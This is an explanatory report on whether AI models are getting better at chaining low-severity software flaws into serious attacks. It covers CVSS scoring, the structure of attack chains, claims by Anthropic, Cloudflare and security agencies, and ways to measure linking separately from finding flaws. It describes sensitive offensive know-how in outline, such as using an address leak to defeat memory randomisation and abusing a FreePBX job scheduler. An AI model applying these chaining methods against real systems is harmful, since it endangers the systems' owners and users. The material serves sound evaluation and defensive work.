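# Are AI systems getting better at linking minor software flaws into serious attacks? The claim and how to test it

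## Software flaws, attack chains and how AI models are tested on them

An attack chain is a sequence of two or more steps against a computer system in which each step makes the next one possible. A step may use a mistake in the software or a feature that works as intended. Together, the steps can do serious harm that none could do alone. Skilled people have built such chains by hand for many years. Security companies and AI developers now say that AI models increasingly do the same, using flaws that nobody rushed to fix because each was minor on its own.

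### Flaws, exploits and severity scores

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in software or its configuration that lets someone do something they should not be able to do. The effect is often small. A flaw might reveal one database record or let a visitor save a file in only one folder. An exploit is a program or procedure that uses one or more flaws to gain something forbidden. When a flaw gives only a limited power, such as reading a stretch of protected memory, security researchers call that power an exploit primitive because it can be a building block for something larger. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. An N-day is already public, but many owners of the software may not have installed the fix.

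Most public flaws carry a severity score, usually on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which a US non-profit called FIRST maintains. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about the flaw, including whether an attacker can reach it over a network or only from the machine itself, and whether the attacker needs an account or a user's unwitting help. Other questions cover how badly the flaw damages the secrecy, correctness and availability of the system's data. A formula turns the answers into a number from 0 to 10. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public catalogue of flaws, sets out the severity bands in its *Vulnerability Metrics*: 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 and above critical. A minor flaw is one in the low or medium band when an analyst judges it alone.

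NVD says that CVSS is "not a measure of risk". The basic score describes the flaw, and leaves out how likely anyone is to use it and how much the affected machine matters to its owner. The score also depends on who assigned it. NIST, the US standards agency that runs NVD, used to add its own score to every submitted flaw. In April 2026 it stopped doing so routinely where the submitter had already supplied one, because submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). For many recent flaws, a "medium" rating is therefore the judgement of whoever reported the flaw to the catalogue, often the maker of the software. Scores can also be too high, because NVD assumes the worst where a maker withholds details, and gives a flaw with no published details a 10.0.

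### Why one flaw is rarely enough

Makers of well-defended software expect to miss some mistakes, so they add layers of protection that limit what an attacker can do with any single mistake. One such layer is address space layout randomisation, which the Linux security project PaX first designed and published in 2001.

A running program keeps its code and data at numbered places in memory, called addresses. If these were the same every time, an attacker could study their own copy of the program to learn where everything is in the victim's copy. Randomisation prevents this by rearranging the main regions of memory, typically each time the program starts. An attacker who has only a flaw that allows writing to memory then doesn't know where to write. The data worth changing could be almost anywhere, and a wrong guess will usually crash the program.

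Suppose the same program has another flaw that only discloses a memory address. An analyst looking at this flaw alone could reasonably call it minor, because it alters nothing and exposes no document or password. But randomisation generally moves a region of memory as a block, so one known address can reveal the position of everything else in that region. The attacker can use the disclosed address to aim the write, and the two flaws together may give the attacker control of the program.

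A severity score can account for a protection without accounting for ways around it. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues types of software weakness, has a scoring scheme called CWSS, which is separate from CVSS. *CWSS v1.0* notes that a single memory-overwriting bug might count as less important if attackers cannot trigger it directly and randomisation reduces its impact. That lower rating is sensible as long as no flaw exists that reveals memory addresses. If someone finds one, the rating stays too low until an analyst reviews it.

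Many programs add a sandbox, a restricted area that cuts running code off from the rest of the computer. Web browsers run the code of the pages they display in one. An attacker who has taken over the sandboxed part still needs a way out, so a full attack may take three flaws:

| Part of the chain | What the attacker must already have | What the attacker then gets |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw that discloses memory | A way to send data to the program | An address inside the program |
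| Flaw that writes to memory | A way to send data to the program, and a known address | Control of the program inside its sandbox |
| Flaw in the sandbox | Control of the program inside its sandbox | Access to the rest of the computer |

### What counts as a link

The middle column of the table lists preconditions and the right-hand column lists gains. A link is a dependency between two parts of a chain: the gain of one meets a precondition of the other. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CHAINAGENT*, a paper about a system that searches web applications for attack chains, put this in a form exact enough to test. Write *C(u)* for the set of gains that part *u* provides and *P(v)* for the set of preconditions of part *v*. The matches between them are

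*M(u, v)* = { (*c*, *p*) : *c* is in *C(u)*, *p* is in *P(v)*, and *c* satisfies *p* }

and a link runs from *u* to *v* whenever *M(u, v)* contains at least one match.

Two flaws are linked when one satisfies a precondition of the other, but a single link may not be enough for a working attack. The writing flaw in the table has two preconditions, and the disclosing flaw satisfies only one of them, so the attacker has to supply the other. Checking whether a flaw satisfies a precondition also takes a good deal of work. For example, a flaw that lets an attacker save files may appear to link to a flaw that runs saved files, but the link fails if the program saves the files in one folder and runs them only from another. To get such cases right, a person or a model has to read how the particular program handles the file.

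### What published chains look like

Before building their system, Wang and colleagues studied how people had chained web flaws in practice. They collected 7,251 published items, such as attack modules and scanning templates, from three public repositories (Metasploit Framework, nuclei-templates and Awesome-POC). An AI model broke each item into steps, and the researchers checked its work against the original and corrected it. They kept an item only if an earlier step made a later one possible. That left 386 chains, about 5% of the total. Chains made up 18% of the Metasploit items but only 2% of the nuclei templates, most of which are meant to detect a flaw, not carry out an attack.

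The 386 chains contain 857 parts, or about 2.2 each, so the typical published web chain is short. Of those parts, 808 are flaws and 49 are intended features of the software, which appear in 12.7% of the chains. One chain targeted FreePBX, a program for running telephone systems. A flaw let an outsider add records to the program's database. That alone would not let the outsider run commands on the machine, but FreePBX has a task scheduler that regularly reads jobs from the same database and carries them out, so the outsider could run commands by adding a job. The scheduler was working as designed, so a search that looks only for flaws would not list it.

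Adjacent parts of the chains form 478 connections, 422 of them from one flaw to another. The researchers labelled each connection by what passes between the two parts. Credentials (passwords, keys and login sessions) are the most common, at 45.0% of the flaw-to-flaw connections. Files account for 19.7%, network access for 14.7%, the program's working memory for 14.2% and database contents for 6.4%. In a typical credential connection, one flaw exposes an administrator's login details, and the next flaw is in a part of the program that only administrators can reach. In 59.2% of the connections from a flaw to an intended feature, the attacker changes a configuration setting that the program later uses.

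Wang and colleagues also asked whether a flaw's standard type predicts which other types it will connect to. They found many-to-many combinations rather than fixed pairings that a tool could look up. A flaw's connections depend on what it lets an attacker do in a particular program. SQL injection, which lets an outsider interfere with the commands a program sends to its database, appears next to both login flaws and file-handling flaws. In one program it reveals passwords, and in another it lets the attacker create a file. Path traversal, which gives access to files outside the permitted folder, pairs with more than ten other types.

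This finding is based on counting which types of flaw occur side by side. The researchers did not test how much better than chance a guess based on type alone would be. It would probably be somewhat better, because their own system uses hints about which types of flaw tend to yield which gains. A searcher can use types to decide where to look, but not to determine whether two given flaws can be linked.

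The sample also covers only web attacks and leaves out memory-corruption flaws, so it contains nothing like the address-randomisation example. The attacker ends up running unauthorised code or commands in 94.8% of the chains, but this share may reflect what people choose to publish as much as what chains can do. The study gives no severity scores for the 857 parts, so it cannot show how many of the chains consist only of minor flaws.

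### Why scoring flaws one at a time misses chains

CVSS rates individual flaws by design. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) discusses chaining but calls it "not a formal metric", and leaves the analyst to work out which flaws combine and to publish a joint score beside the separate ones. The joint score uses the easiest conditions of access and the worst effect found along the chain. In FIRST's example, an entry flaw lets a remote attacker run code with limited effect, provided a user on the target machine takes some action. A separate takeover flaw does severe damage, but only someone who already has an ordinary account on the machine can use it. The entry flaw gives the remote attacker the access needed to use the takeover flaw, so the chain counts as a remote attack with severe damage, which is worse than either flaw alone.

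The takeover flaw in that example is not minor. It has the same attributes as another flaw in the guide that scores 8.5, in the high band, and the chain works by making it reachable from outside. Many attacks that people describe as chains of small flaws could also combine a serious flaw that outsiders can't reach with a small one that gives them access to it. Each case needs to be checked to see whether every part was minor.

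Analysts following the guide should also count only the harm they are confident an attacker can achieve. If a flaw reveals the administrator's password to a remote attacker, the score covers only the leak, not what the attacker might do with the password, because the analyst does not know whether the attacker can reach a login page. That flaw still scores 8.8, so it would not go unnoticed. The rule is fair for scoring a single flaw, but it leaves out how an attacker could use the result to exploit another flaw, and credentials are the most common link between flaws in the study by Wang and colleagues.

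Examining every combination of flaws is difficult because there are so many. A product with 100 known flaws has 9,900 ordered pairs, not counting longer chains or the intended features that might serve as parts of an attack. Researchers have written programs that plan attacks automatically, but Wang and colleagues note that these programs typically start from a list of parts that somebody has already described. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, could change this because they can read source code and propose for themselves what each part requires and what it gives an attacker.

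### How AI systems are put to the test

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model that can also act, usually in a loop in which the model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model uses the output to choose its next command. In security work, the commands might search source code, start a copy of the target program or run a trial exploit. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) attributes the promise of such agents to their combination of understanding text, reasoning and calling tools. The loop matters for linking flaws because an agent can test a supposed link on a running program and find out if it fails.

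The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, splits the work into tasks, keeps notes from one task to the next, and stops the run. The same model can produce very different results in different harnesses. In a test by Wang and colleagues, one model identified several times as many correct links in a harness built for chains as in a general programming harness. When a company reports that this year's system found chains that last year's missed, the improvement may therefore come from the model, the harness, or both.

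A token budget limits how much text a model may read and write on a task, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token takes computing time, so a larger budget costs more. It also lets an agent read more of the program, try more combinations and recover from more dead ends, so an agent that fails on a small budget may succeed on a larger one. The effects of budget and harness are hard to separate in practice. In that same comparison, the chain-building harness used about 447 million tokens over 15 web applications, and the general one used about 218 million.

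A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, used to compare different systems or successive versions of one system. The most obvious measure for attacks is end-to-end success, the share of attempts that complete the whole attack. Some of these tests take place in a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for practising attacks, where a chain may run across many machines. End-to-end success is hard to dispute, but it does not show why an agent failed. The agent may have missed a flaw, missed a connection, or seen both and been unable to write working code. Link recall measures only whether a system finds the connections. It is the share of true links, among the parts a system has already found, that the system identifies. If an agent has found parts with four true links among them and reports three of those links, its link recall is 75%.

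A benchmark loses much of its value if its answers were in the model's training data, because a model that repeats a published attack chain from memory can score as well as one that works the chain out. Researchers call this problem contamination. Tests built on N-day flaws are especially prone to it, because people publish explanations of these flaws, often with working exploits, and developers train models on large amounts of public text.

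## What is claimed, by whom, and what would have to be true

Most of the recent statements of this claim go back to Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, considered this general-purpose language model strikingly good at computer security tasks. Instead of putting it on general sale, the company gave access to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before models of similar ability became common. Some of those companies then published their own accounts, and government agencies issued advice.

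### Anthropic on Mythos Preview

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly a dozen cases in which the model combined two, three or sometimes four flaws into a working attack on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. These attacks let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could reach over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack.

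The team also compared Mythos Preview with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, which had found a set of flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code. Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the team repeated the experiment. The difference in exploit writing is large, but the test left out the browser's sandbox and other outer defences, so a model could succeed without the multi-layer chain that an attack on a real browser needs.

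Anthropic sells access to its models, and this was the technical case for a new one. Outsiders could check little of it in April, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed and Anthropic was withholding the details. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which would let it prove later that it had those documents at the time. Carlini and colleagues concede that a fingerprint does not show what a document contains. But they also disclosed several failures, which pure marketing would have left out.

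### Cloudflare's comparison of models

Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 18 May, offers the most direct support for the idea that linking in particular has improved. Cloudflare's network filters traffic to millions of web applications. The company had been testing several models on its own code, and in the spring it used Mythos Preview to search more than fifty of its repositories (collections of source code). The harness split the search among many agents and had others check their findings.

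Cloudflare ran other frontier models, the most capable at the time, through the same harness. These models found "a fair number" of the same flaws and sometimes reasoned about them better than the testers expected. But a typical model would find an interesting flaw, explain well why it mattered, and then stop before building the chain or establishing whether anyone could exploit the flaw. Mythos Preview went on to combine the pieces into a working demonstration. Cloudflare concluded that a model can now take low-severity flaws that would otherwise sit in a backlog and join them into one more serious exploit.

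Running several models on the same code in the same harness is the right kind of comparison, because it shows that a model can match another at finding flaws and still complete fewer chains. But Cloudflare published no counts, so readers cannot tell how many chains Mythos Preview completed or how many attempts each model had. It also did not say which other models took part or how much computing each used. Cloudflare wrote that the new model works so differently from earlier ones that a clean comparison is difficult, and it chose to describe what the model could do rather than benchmark it.

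The phrase "the same harness" is ambiguous, because Cloudflare used Mythos Preview to rework its harness to suit that model's strengths and did not specify whether the other models ran in the original or the reworked version. If they ran in the reworked version, some of their shortfall may come from using tools designed for a different model. A model that left a chain unfinished may also have given up or refused to continue. Mythos Preview lacked the extra safeguards that developers add to models on general sale, so refusals could account for part of the gap.

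Cloudflare's example of a chain has a different problem, which is that it involves only one flaw, and that flaw may itself be serious. The attacker starts with a single memory flaw and develops it in stages to gain increasing control over the program. Security researchers do call this chaining, since each stage yields an exploit primitive that the next one uses. But developing one flaw in stages takes a different skill from noticing that two separate flaws, perhaps in different parts of a program, can be combined.

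Cloudflare has a commercial interest too. Its main advice was to place defences in front of applications so that attackers cannot reach the flaws behind them, and it pointed out that its products do this. It therefore has a reason to stress danger in general, but less reason to invent the pattern it described, in which rival models did well at finding flaws but badly at linking them.

### How the claim spread

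Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, has made a weaker and a stronger version of the claim. In April its research group, Unit 42, published *Fracturing Software Security With Frontier AI Models*, which reported that frontier models were strong at identifying flaws and complex chains of them when they could read a program's source code. Given only compiled code, the form that a computer runs, they did little better than models already on sale to the public. The group did not expect AI to create entirely new attack techniques. By July the company's chief information officer, Meerah Rajavel, was telling TechCentral, a South African news site, that models had combined weaknesses into attack paths that departed from established methods. She said that fixing the worst-rated flaws first "has been rendered obsolete".

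The two statements are compatible if the new paths consist of familiar techniques, and Carlini and colleagues describe their own exploits as new combinations of known building blocks. Rajavel's claim is still stronger because it drops the limit on compiled code. The interview contains no figures for chaining. The limit on compiled code may have weakened since. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos Preview had built 8 full exploit chains from 21 patches to the Windows kernel, for which it had no source code.

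Government advice is not always independent evidence, even though agencies have no product to sell. In Australia, the wording grew firmer over four months. On 9 April, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, advised organisations to consider installing every patch regardless of severity, because lower-severity flaws "can be chained together". In July, the agency's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warned that attackers "may use AI" to exploit such a chain. In August, guidance for company boards from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) listed chaining among frontier models' abilities, and AICD, the Australian company directors' institute, repeated the point to its members as fact. An update from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) presents the April advice as a response to Anthropic's announcement, so the two may rest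 on the same observation.

CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, did run its own test. In *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now*, it argued that the newest models are dangerous because they can chain findings across several steps, not only because they find so many. Its engineers had already built a system of specialised agents that share what they discover, and they found that these agents could chain flaws of different types in working applications. They gave no counts either. But they used publicly available models and did the work before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which fits poorly with Cloudflare's view that this model marked the change. Chains in web applications may be easier than chains in the low-level code that Cloudflare and Anthropic examined.

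Other agencies have emphasized risks other than linking. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), issued on 15 April, did not include linking in its list of what such models can do, and its first recommendation was to fix high and critical flaws. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has stressed scale. Its head, Richard Horne, attributed the coming rise in incidents to old weaknesses that attackers can now find and exploit in far greater numbers, according to The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, quoted the centre's November guidance on recent attacks by AI agents, which said that the weaknesses were not new and the tools were common, but the attacks had become faster, more persistent and cheaper. This is consistent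 with the claim, since attackers can chain old weaknesses as well as new ones, but it shows that successful AI attacks could multiply without any improvement in linking.

Researchers disagree about which part of the work was hard. Spencer Whitman, of the AI security company Gray Swan, told Fortune (2026) that the difficult part of Anthropic's result was finding the flaws in large codebases and then testing the exploits. Adam Kues, of the security company Searchlight Cyber, was more impressed by the linking of flaws into an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that in July he used an OpenAI model to build an exploit chain against the website software WordPress, and that he said no researcher could have found and completed it in ten hours without AI.

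In October, Anthropic reported that an unreleased model had found five attack chains in widely used browsers and operating systems, according to Kumari's *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*. Kumari describes one of the five, a remote crash of Windows, as using a single flaw. Root.cz's *Nepublikovaný model Anthropicu sestavil exploity pro Chrome, Safari, Android, Windows i Linux* adds that the results come only from Anthropic and have not been independently reproduced.

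### Why linking might be improving

Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws. Carlini and colleagues wrote that these abilities "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". Only Anthropic knows in full what went into the training, and the model may still have read about exploits. Carlini and colleagues also say that language models have an encyclopaedic knowledge of past flaws.

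If the explanation is right, other developers' models should also learn to link flaws as they get better at programming, whether or not anyone intends it. There would also be no particular reason for linking to improve faster than other security skills, since the same general improvements would raise them all.

Reasoning over code matters because a model has to work out from the source what each flaw requires and what an attacker gains from it. Greater autonomy helps at a later stage. Carlini and colleagues observe that some defences make an attack tedious but not impossible, and that models get through tedious steps quickly when many copies run at once. Siddharth Deshpande, a director at Palo Alto Networks, made a similar point, as much about persistence as skill, in GovInsider's *Why AI is making ‘low-severity’ vulnerabilities more dangerous*. He said that an agent with a goal can run day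 and night, and that it becomes more effective as its operator supplies more resources and context.

Cloudflare gave particular credit to Mythos Preview's cycle of writing, running and correcting code to prove that a suspected flaw was real. When the model is linking flaws into an attack, this cycle can keep it from adding more steps that depend on one that doesn't work.

The cycle depends on a clear signal of success. Memory errors provide one because standard tools detect them almost perfectly. Carlini and colleagues note that there is no such automatic check for logic flaws, where a program does something its designers never meant to allow. The cycle should therefore help most with memory-corruption chains and less with some kinds of web chain.

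The cycle also needs a harness that lets the model compile and run code, so better harnesses may explain part of the trend. The Australian Signals Directorate noted in July that well-designed harnesses get strong results from widely available AI tools.

### Four claims in one sentence

"AI models are getting better at linking minor flaws into serious attacks" can mean at least four things. Each could be true while the others are false, and a different result would count against each.

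| Claim | Result that would make it false |
|---|---|
| Models complete more chains | On the same targets, with the same harness and token budget, newer models complete no more chains than older ones |
| Models link better when the parts are known | Given the same list of parts, newer models identify no larger share of the true links, or do so only by reporting more false ones |
| Models look for parts because of their role in a chain | A model with an unfinished chain searches no differently from a model without one |
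| Linking has improved more than other skills | Over the same series of models, finding flaws or writing exploits has improved at least as much as linking |

Almost all the public evidence is about the number of completed chains, and most of it records successes by one model at one time. The 8 Windows chains from 21 patches show what Mythos Preview could do in June, but showing a trend requires an older model's result on the same patches.

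A rise in completed chains would not show that linking had improved, because a chain also requires other skills. Suppose an attack takes five steps: finding two flaws, spotting the link between them, and writing the code to use each flaw. If a model succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*, it completes the chain with probability *p*⁵. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 for every step raises the completion rate from about 3% to about 33%, a tenfold increase, although the success rate for linking has risen only 1.6-fold. If linking had stayed at 0.5 and only the other four steps had improved to 0.8, the completion rate would still have risen to about 20%.

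A tester has to measure link recall to find out whether models are getting better at linking flaws. Cloudflare's comparison comes closest to doing this because the other models had found many of the same flaws themselves, but Cloudflare judged those models on finished exploits.

The idea that models search for parts to fill a role is the most ambitious of the four. A skilled attacker who can write to memory but does not know which address to target will look for a flaw that discloses addresses. A model that searches this way can ignore most of a program instead of collecting flaws at random and hoping that some fit together. It is unclear from published accounts which of these models do. Carlini and colleagues describe Mythos Preview as identifying a set of flaws and then chaining them, which suggests collecting first. In one of their Linux exploits, the model had a flaw that could only read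 memory and used a second flaw to finish the attack, which looks more like a targeted search. But they had first given the model a list of 100 known flaws, so it may have picked the second from the list. The order in which a model finds its parts is also weak evidence, since it can find a useful part by chance at the right moment. A better test would be to change which part is missing and check whether the model's search changes too.

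Whether linking has improved more than other skills depends partly on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reports that the security firm Forescout tested 50 models on finding flaws and writing exploits. In 2026, all of them completed the basic finding tasks and half could produce working exploits. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed the finding tasks and 93% had failed the exploit tasks. The pass rate for finding therefore rose by 55 percentage points, from 45% to 100%, and the rate for exploits by about 43 points, from 7% to 50%. Finding improved more in points, but exploit writing improved more as a ratio, growing about sevenfold while finding grew a little over twofold. The finding tasks also can't measure further progress now that every model passes them. Neither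 kind of task isolates linking, so comparing its growth with theirs requires a separate measure of linking, and the choice between points and ratios has to be made before seeing the results.

### What "minor" has to mean

All four claims also depend on the word "minor", which the public statements use loosely. "Minor" cannot mean "insufficient alone", because every necessary part of a chain is insufficient alone, including serious flaws such as the takeover flaw in FIRST's example.

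Several of the best-known cases do not clearly involve minor flaws. Anthropic's procedure in April ended with an agent that filtered out real but minor bugs, leaving the more serious ones. In October, according to Root.cz, all 62 Chrome flaws connected with Anthropic's report were rated high or critical. Kues's model combined two WordPress flaws with severity scores of 9.8 and 5.9. Only the second is minor, and Infosecurity Magazine described it as "high-severity", although 5.9 falls in the medium band.

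Rajavel and Cloudflare seem instead to mean flaws that developers knew about and left alone. That meaning is reasonable, and arguably matters most to a defender. To support the claim in this sense, a company would have to show from its records that it had seen each flaw and postponed the fix before a model used it in a chain. Cloudflare tested its own code and would have such records, but it has not published them.

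A workable definition is that an analyst, judging each flaw in the chain alone, must rate every one low or medium. The chain may also use intended features, which have no score. The analyst should not work for whoever is making the claim, and should score each flaw before learning of the chain, because knowing how an attack ends makes each step look worse. N-days often have such a score in the public record, but someone has to produce one for zero-days. Anthropic's outside reviewers agreed exactly with its model's severity rating on 89% of 198 reports, which suggests that models could do some of this work. However, Anthropic sends those reviewers its most severe findings, so their agreement is weak evidence that a model can tell a minor flaw from a serious one.

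## Measuring how well a model links flaws, apart from how well it finds them

Since a rise in completed chains can come from any of the skills involved, a tester needs a way to tell better linking from better finding. Consider an invented chain of three flaws joined by two links. Suppose that a system finds each flaw with probability 0.6 and makes each link with probability 0.5, that success at one step does not affect the others, and that the system never fails at writing the exploit code. It then completes the chain with probability

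0.6³ × 0.5² = 0.054

or 5.4% of the time. A year later, the developer tests a new version, which completes the chain about one time in seven. Either of two improvements could produce that result:

| | Finds each flaw | Makes each link | Completes the chain | Completes it when it has found all three flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 0.60 | 0.50 | 5.4% | 25% |
| Better at finding | 0.85 | 0.50 | 15.4% | 25% |
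| Better at linking | 0.60 | 0.80 | 13.8% | 64% |

The two improved systems have nearly the same total, but only one links better than before. To tell them apart, the tester has to record which flaws each system found and look at the attempts in which it found all three.

Counting correct links instead of completed chains does not solve the problem, because a system can report a true link only if it has found the flaws at both ends. The original system reports 2 × 0.6² × 0.5 = 0.36 correct links per attempt on average. The system with better finding reports 0.72, twice as many, although its linking has not changed, while the system with better linking reports only 0.58.

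Much of the public evidence could therefore reflect better finding rather than better linking. This includes Cloudflare's comparison, in which the other models found many of the same flaws as Mythos Preview but not necessarily all. If a model finds each of those flaws 80% of the time, it will find all three flaws in a given three-flaw chain only about half the time (0.8³ = 51%). Some of the models that stopped early may not have found every flaw they needed.

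### Why the steps do not simply multiply

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, tested how well this kind of multiplication predicts how often agents succeed. They split each of ten tasks into ordered steps and started the agent at each step as if it had already completed the earlier ones. They then multiplied the steps' success rates and compared the product with the results of 100 complete runs. When they counted only runs that passed every step in the prescribed order, the product was accurate for all but one task. When they counted any run that reached the right answer, the product was clearly wrong for seven of the ten tasks, and generally too low. The agents had reached some answers by routes that the list of steps left out.

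Software also often has several routes to the same attack. Two different flaws may reveal the same password, for example, and an attacker needs only one of them. An attacker is therefore more likely to complete at least one chain than to complete a particular one, and the gap depends on how many alternatives the software contains.

The invented example also assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption fails when a single hidden factor decides every step. Suppose a model refuses to do security work in half of its runs and succeeds at everything in the other half. A tester who measures two steps separately will record 50% for each and predict 25% for the pair, but the model completes both in 50% of runs. Reducing refusals would appear to improve finding, linking and exploit writing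 all at once.

An agent's chance of completing a chain also depends on how much progress it loses when it fails. Suppose it has *B* tries in total to complete a chain of *k* steps, and each try at a step has a small probability *p* of success. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give approximations for two extreme cases. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, its probability of completing the chain is about *Bp*ᵏ. If it keeps all its progress, the probability is about (*Bp*)ᵏ/*k*!, where *k*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*. With 20 tries, three steps and a 1% chance of success on each try, the first formula gives 0.002% and the second about 0.1%. A harness that saves the agent's findings between tries can therefore raise the completion rate more than fiftyfold without improving the model at any step.

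Small gains at every step can also look like a sudden new ability. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports how 19 models scored on a test of multi-step reasoning. Models trained with less than a certain amount of computing power scored near zero, and scores rose sharply above that amount. The paper suggests that errors accumulating across steps could produce this curve without any new ability. The same effect could explain an abrupt rise in completed chains.

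### A newer model that found more and finished less

One model can be better than another at finding a flaw but worse at the steps that follow. Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, built a security task in which an agent must discover a randomly generated value, carry out a series of set actions, and then use the value to obtain the final result. They recorded whether the agent ever saw the value in each run. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash completed only 5 of its first 15 runs. In nine of the ten failed runs it never found the value, so those failures don't show that it forgot the value or failed to reuse it.

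The researchers suspected that the model was wasting effort trying to log in to one service when it should have been reading the pages of another. To test this, they ran new trials in matched pairs. The agent received a hint about which services were which in one run of each pair, and an equally long message with no useful content in the other. The hint raised the share of runs that found the value from 65.5% to 95.4%, and the share that completed the task from 64.4% to 94.3%. The model was the same in both runs, so its end-to-end success rose by about 30 percentage points because the hint removed one obstacle to finding the value.

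Shao and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Gemini 3.7 Flash. Without the hint, this newer model found the value in 98.9% of runs but completed the task in only 44.0%, a lower share than the older model. Across all conditions, the older model completed the task in 97.6% of the runs in which it found the value, and the newer one did so in 36.1%. This time, the hint reduced the share of runs in which the model found the value to 79.1%.

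This result does not show that newer models are worse at linking flaws. The study compares only two models, both from one developer, and its task tests carrying a value forward, which is only one part of an attack chain. The researchers did not establish why the newer model failed in the later steps. They kept the harness and its limits unchanged, including a cap of 1,024 tokens on each reply, which may hamper a model that reasons at greater length. The fall from 64.4% to 44.0% also does not show, on its own, that the newer model was much better at the first half of the task.

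### Handling both parts but missing the connection

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the "compositionality gap" as the share of cases in which a model answers two questions correctly on their own but fails a question that requires both answers. For example, a model may know which country a park is in and what that country's capital is, yet fail to name the capital of the country where the park lies. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) found this kind of failure in up to 18% of cases.

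General knowledge questions differ greatly from software flaws, and a combined question indicates that there is something to combine. Still, the results make it plausible that linking is partly a separate skill and deserves its own score. *DiagChain* (2026), a defensive security benchmark in which agents reconstruct past attacks from computer logs, already scores finding the evidence separately from grouping and ordering it.

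### How the ChainAgent study measured linking

For flaws in source code, the most direct measurement comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested their system ChainAgent on 15 web applications written in PHP, a common language for websites. The applications range from about 4,000 to 274,000 lines of code and include WordPress. The goal of every search was to run unauthorised commands on the server.

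ChainAgent is a harness that starts from the goal and searches the source code for anything that would provide it. When it finds a part, meaning a flaw or a useful intended feature, a language model writes down what the part requires (its preconditions) and what it gives an attacker (its gains). ChainAgent then searches for ways to meet each unmet precondition and for intended features that could use each gain. It also compares every new part with all the earlier ones and records a link wherever a gain meets a precondition. The result is a graph in which the points are parts and the arrows are links.

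Wang and colleagues compared ChainAgent with Codex, OpenAI's general-purpose coding agent. They ran both agents with the same three models, and also ran Codex with a fourth, GPT-5.4, which OpenAI recommends for it.

To score the results, the researchers needed a graph of the true parts and links. They pooled everything that any run of either harness reported and added flaws that earlier researchers had documented in these applications. Codex then tried to write a working demonstration of each candidate. The researchers ran each working demonstration to confirm its effect, and where Codex had failed, two of them read the source code to decide whether the candidate was real. They accepted a link only after confirming that the gain of one part met the precondition of the other. The finished graph has 307 parts with a path to the goal.

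Link recall follows from this graph. Let *T* be the set of true links on paths to the goal, *F* the set of true parts on those paths that a system found, and *R* the set of links that the system reported. The links that the system had a fair chance to identify are those with both ends in *F*:

*T*(*F*) = { (*u*, *v*) in *T* : *u* is in *F* and *v* is in *F* }

Link recall is the share of these that the system reported:

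link recall = |*R* ∩ *T*(*F*)| / |*T*(*F*)|

The vertical bars mean "the number of members of", and ∩ means the members that two sets share. If a system finds the first two flaws of a three-flaw chain, link recall counts only the link between those two. Missing the third flaw lowers the system's score for finding flaws but does not change its link recall. Link recall also does not depend on exploit writing, since neither harness had to carry out the chains it proposed.

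### What the counts say about finding and linking

| Model | Harness | Parts found, of 307 | Links identified, of those with both ends found | Link recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Codex | 77 | 42 of 70 | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | ChainAgent | 129 | 185 of 223 | 83.0% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | Codex | 115 | 44 of 109 | 40.4% |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | ChainAgent | 132 | 107 of 162 | 66.0% |
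| GLM-5.3-Flash | Codex | 55 | 23 of 38 | 60.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | ChainAgent | 137 | 90 of 151 | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Codex | 40 | 8 of 18 | 44.4% |

Wang and colleagues emphasise that ChainAgent identified up to 4.4 times as many correct links as Codex, 185 against 42 with the DeepSeek model. Most of that difference arose because ChainAgent found both ends of 223 true links, while Codex found both ends of only 70. Codex identified 60% of the links whose two ends it had found. At that rate, it would have identified about 134 links if it had found the same parts as ChainAgent. Better finding therefore explains about 92 of the 143 extra links, and better linking explains the other 51.

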